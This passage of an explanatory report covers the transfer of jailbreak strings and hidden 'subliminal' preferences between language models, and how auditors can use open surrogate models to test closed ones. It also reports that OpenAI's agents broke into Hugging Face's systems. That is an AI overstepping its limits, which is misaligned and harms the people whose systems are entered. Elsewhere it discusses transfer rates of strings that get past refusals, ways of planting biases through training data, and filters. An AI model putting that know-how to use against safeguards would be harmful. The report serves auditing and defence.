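Every condition produced more students that beat the controls than chance would, but the effect was usually far stronger within one model than between models. The medians understate this difference because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when only the tokenizer changes.

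A biased teacher evidently favours certain numbers, and sometimes that preference alone is enough to transfer most of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The best trained version mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues found no effect when training adjusted all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, although Tang and colleagues did find one in Pythia-160M. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual procedure passed on a bias in only one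 of four models.

Hidden preferences transfer between model families more easily through ordinary-looking text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a later report from LASR Labs, researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday questions briefly while expressing a love of Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, and then any that GPT-5-mini flagged as possibly favouring it. Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B still came to prefer the subject after training on the remaining answers, while models trained on clean answers did not.

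The researchers accept that the transfer isn't strictly subliminal, because the text keeps faint associations with its subject. The New York answers recommend public transport, and the Stalin answers repeat the phrase "forging ahead". Some student models ended up preferring Lenin to Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy to Catholicism, which suggests that the text passed on a general area of meaning rather than the exact subject. One commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 samples of the data with the most obvious ones removed. The model identified New York and the UK, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan.

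Other commenters preferred the name "subtle generalization". They argued that any model trained on human text can learn the association between tweed and Britain, whereas a link between wolves and certain numbers may exist only inside one model. Associations like the one between tweed and Britain play the same role in training as readable fragments do in garbled prompts.

Transfer through a prompt works differently from both. A prompt leaves the target's weights unchanged and has to produce its effect in a single reading. Training adds up thousands of small weight changes, so a collection of text can pass on a preference even if no line in it would have a noticeable effect as a prompt. A shared starting point matters in training because the student's weights change from that point. A prompt changes no weights, so evil twins could transfer from Vicuna to Gemini Pro without a common base model.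 The claim about GPT-3 and ChatGPT also concerns prompts, so it is neither weakened by the failure of number lists to transfer between model families nor supported by the success of ordinary-looking text.

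## What a transfer test can tell an auditor about a deployed system

An auditor with only black-box access to a closed model depends on an open surrogate model to find garbled inputs to test on it. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor using only black-box methods would probably miss failures caused by unintelligible text, because neither human intuition nor an unguided search is likely to find them.

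### An audit by surrogate

1. The auditor decides which effect to look for and what counts as a hit, for example an answer to a request that the system normally refuses.
2. The auditor runs searches on one or more open models and keeps the strings that have the effect there.
3. Each string goes to the closed system several times, together with controls: the same request with no string, and with a random string of the same length.
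4. A person or another model judges the answers without knowing which input produced them.
5. The auditor reports the counts with the exact version name, the date and the settings.

The controls matter because a system may sometimes comply without the string. Suppose it complies in all five runs with the string and in none of five runs without it. If the string made no difference and the system complied with probability p each time, the chance of this result would be p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 1 in 1,024. That is convincing for one string, but an auditor who tries 100 strings could have up to a 9% chance of at least one such false hit. With ten runs of each kind, the maximum for a single string falls to about 1 in a million.

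An auditor learns little more from repeating a test than from running it once if the system always gives the same answer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs in every repeat, even though the researchers had switched off caching (the reuse of stored results).

A confirmed hit proves that the version tested has the weakness, whichever model the string came from. A miss is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent, because the string may depend on a quirk of the surrogate, and a different string might have worked. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that failures exist, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are none without further assumptions.

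### How many strings to try

If each string works on the target with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Transfer rate | Where a rate like this occurred | Strings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | garbled prompts from Vicuna on GPT-4 (2024) | 4 |
| 36% | the same prompts on Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 7 |
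| 2% | strings against refusals on Claude 2 (2023) | 149 |

(The rate for Claude 2 is for several strings together, so a single string would do worse and the auditor would need more than 149.)

Testing 149 strings, with ten runs with each string and ten without it, takes 2,980 queries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how fast outsiders can send queries may prevent them from getting statistically significant results.

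The same formula puts a limit on the transfer rate when there are no hits. If the true rate is r, the chance of no hits in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An auditor who sees no hits in 100 attempts can say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below 2.95%. With 25 attempts, the limit would be 11%.

Even with a limit of 3% on the success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 strings might have up to 30 that work, and one may be enough. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a hit. The limit also applies only to strings from the same search on the same surrogate, so it doesn't cover a readable prompt that someone writes by hand.

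### Strings that fail together

Strings from one method are not independent, because they share a source model and a search procedure. If these are wrong for the target, all the strings may fail. The strings that Zou and colleagues tried on GPT-4 in 2023 also tended to succeed on the same requests.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all search methods produce strings that never work on a certain target, while the other half produce strings that work 4% of the time. The average rate is 2%, so the formula calls for 149 strings. But if the auditor picks one method at random and makes all 149 strings with it, the chance of a hit is

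0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁴⁹) = 50%

rather than 95%. More strings won't help, since half the time the method doesn't work at all. If the auditor instead makes 15 strings with each of ten methods, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96¹⁵)¹⁰ = 93%

for almost the same number of queries. A varied set of surrogates and search methods is therefore worth more than a large set of similar strings.

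Dependence also weakens the limit after a run of misses. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of strings in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If 100 strings come from ten searches, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3, they are worth about 27 independent strings, and the limit rises from 3% to 10.5%. If all the strings from a search succeed or fail together, they are worth only ten, and the limit is 26%. An auditor can estimate ρ from the hits on other targets, but not from a test in which everything failed.

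### Which open model to search

An auditor wants a surrogate that responds to small changes in the text as the closed model does. *Surrogate Fidelity* offers a way to measure this. Researchers at Meta gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read, and calculated the log-odds of "yes" for each question, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

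The measure of agreement between two models was r², the share of the variation in one model's figures that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the median r² was 0.67 for the log-odds but 0.40 for the changes. In the worst pair, r² for the changes was 0.03, so the open model was almost useless as a guide to which sentences matter for the closed one.

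Even the 0.67 is partly due to both models often getting the answer right. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o had an r² of 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer. So two models with similar test scores may still be a poor match for an audit.

The changes are the more relevant measure, because a search works by changing text. An auditor could use them to choose among several open models before running any searches. A good score would not guarantee transfer, though, because removing a sentence is very different from adding gibberish. The measurement also requires log-probabilities, which were not available to users for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so the researchers had to leave those models out. For them, an auditor could use a cruder measure and count how often removing a sentence flips the answer in both the open model and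 the closed one.

### Filters and hidden instructions

A deployed system is more than a language model. The developer may add instructions that the user doesn't see, and separate programs may block suspicious inputs or harmful outputs. A search on an open model alone doesn't account for these additions.

Suppose 30% of an auditor's strings would affect the closed model itself, but an input filter blocks 95% of them. Only 1.5% of the strings then produce a hit, so the auditor needs 199 strings instead of 9 for a 95% chance of at least one hit. If the filter detects gibberish in general, every string may fail, however many the auditor tries.

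When a filter determines the result of a transfer test, the result is correct for the system but doesn't show how the model behaves on its own. Casper and colleagues consider this a defect of black-box access, because an auditor can't study the filters separately. The distinction matters if the developer uses the same model in another product without the filter. Charnock and colleagues likewise warn that a deployed product's guardrails can hide its model's capabilities.

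*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for testing the whole system because black-box results are faithful to how it would behave in practice. Someone who wants to know whether members of the public can get a harmful answer today should test the product with its filters on. Ideally, an auditor would also test the model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that this doesn't require white-box access, since a developer can give an auditor black-box access to versions without refusal training or with the filters switched off.

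### Versions, published strings and fine-tuning

The result of a transfer test applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Outsiders can repeat the tests by Zou and colleagues only if OpenAI still serves the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A test of a later model under the same brand name would be a new experiment. Nobody can exactly repeat the six questions Wang and colleagues asked, because the versions they tested are unknown. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested after the developer has replaced it.

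A string becomes less useful as a test once it is published, because a developer can block that exact text or train the model to refuse it. The text may also enter later training data by accident, along with whatever people wrote about it. If a well-known string fails on a new model, the developer may have fixed the weakness or only stopped that string from working. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern about tests in general, since a developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

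An auditor can check whether the weakness remains by testing fresh strings made with the published procedure. If 50 published strings all fail and 10 of 50 fresh ones work, the weakness is still there. The fresh strings should stay private until the audit is over.

Fine-tuning can also separate a deployed model from an open relative. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, show how a developer can use it to interfere with searches on purpose. They choose a set of "trap" tokens and train the model so that these look promising to a search but don't lead to harmful answers. Let L be the loss that the search tries to lower. One part of the training reduces the average of

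max(0, L(with trap tokens) − L(with random tokens) + γ)

which is zero only when the trap tokens look better to the search by at least a margin γ. Another part keeps the loss for trap tokens high enough that a harmful answer remains unlikely. The search then tends to settle on strings that don't work.

Du and colleagues report that, across several open models and search methods, searches succeeded less than 0.01% of the time on average, while the models kept their performance on ordinary tasks. The adjustment adds about 16 megabytes on average. So a small change can make two models respond very differently to a search even though they answer everyday questions almost identically, and an auditor who picked a surrogate by its everyday answers wouldn't notice the difference.

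The defence is also a problem for auditors with white-box access, because it is meant to make searches fail. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some strings may still work, and they aim to make those traceable. So while a failed gradient search on the real model is better evidence than a failed transfer test that no working string exists, it isn't proof.

### A test on GPT-5.1

No published audit appears to have tested inputs found on a surrogate model against a closed model current in late 2026. The nearest thing is an experiment in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which used text optimised on Llama 3.1 8B to move a product up a language model's ranking. The same text was then tested on other models, including the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded.

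| Model | Average position of the promoted product |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source model) | 3.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 |
| Deepseek-7B | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 |

The added text kept nearly all its effect on the three other open models but lost much of it on GPT-5.1. The researchers describe the effect on GPT-5.1 as partial and call reliable attacks on closed models an open problem. Judging how much of the effect remained requires knowing where the products would have ranked without the added text. A random position averages 5.5 on a list of ten and 10.5 on a list of twenty, so 5.76 could mean no effect on the shorter list or a large effect on the longer one.

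The inserted text was also natural language, so this tests persuasive or distracting wording more than hidden token meanings. The contrast between targets is useful to an auditor because the results on three open models of similar size did not indicate that the effect would be so much weaker on GPT-5.1.

### How much access an auditor needs

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if the auditor could search the closed model directly. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Access to gradients would remove the need for a surrogate model, and access to activations would let the auditor look for a problem inside the model instead of waiting for an input that triggers it. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. Black-box tests can only provide evidence against this behavior by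 collecting conversations in which it doesn't occur. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

Developers worry that such access could expose weights, trade secrets or ways around their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that developers already accept a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing, but Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

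There are several options between the two positions:

| Access | What it adds to a surrogate audit | Main concern for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | nothing | misuse of the answers |
| Output probabilities | shows effects too weak to change the answer | reveals details of the design |
| Remote tools for gradients and activations | a search on the real model, while the weights stay on the company's servers | someone might reconstruct the weights |
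| A secure room on the company's premises | unrestricted white-box tests | leaks through people; staff time |
| Embedded evaluators | training records and conversations with staff | trade secrets in published findings |

An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities can learn from some misses. Suppose a string raises the model's chance of complying from 0.1% to 2%. In ten runs, the auditor would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing only refusals and recording a miss. The probabilities would show a twentyfold rise, so the auditor would know that the string was worth improving.

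The same numbers can reveal a model's width, d, which is the number of activations in its final list. To score the possible next tokens, the model combines that list with a fixed list for each token. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same d patterns, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects more than d complete sets can find d by counting how many are independent. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of how limited access can expose design details, which companies treat as secret.

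Casper and colleagues describe remote audits in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities, as an example for on-site work. Financial auditing provides a model for legal safeguards, with its confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

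But more access doesn't automatically mean better evidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, open models agreed closely in their attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each part of the text, with a median r² of 0.90. Yet in the median pair, these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in which sentences mattered to the other model's answer. Anyone who can query a model and read its log-probabilities can find out which sentences matter by deleting them. White-box access is valuable for the experiments it permits, but looking at the internals is not enough by itself.

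Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make such arrangements easier to compare. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level, for models with a significant jump in capability, adds some access to internals and substantial information. The highest gives white-box access and comprehensive information. They suggest the levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

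### What companies have agreed to since September 2026

Developers mostly decide for themselves what outsiders may see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). By early 2026, government institutes in the United States and Britain and a few nonprofits already had more access than the public. Early that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

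In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The pledges followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

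Anthropic reported progress on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators are meant to see the information and publish their conclusions. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

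Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less generous terms, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. But judging a risk can require facts that a company regards as secret.

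Payment is another concern. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including saved copies of models, source code and training data.

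- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people there for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
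- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics replied that this is not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

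Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that the agreement allows Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every audit by surrogate should include the same permission, because a report of "no hits" means little unless readers know how many strings the auditor tried, where they came from and whether the filters were on.

None of these projects is mainly about odd inputs. Goodfire's work involves the models' internals, so it comes closest to the access a direct search would need. In its OpenAI assessment, METR can sample from saved copies of the model. This would let it test strings found using a surrogate model without the public product's filters, but sampling alone doesn't provide gradients.

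Even an auditor with good access is limited by time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

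The law gives some auditors a stronger position. In the United States, Illinois has its own audit law, but the federal approach relies on voluntary commitments. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. Experts with that access could run a search on the model itself and would need a surrogate only to plan their tests.
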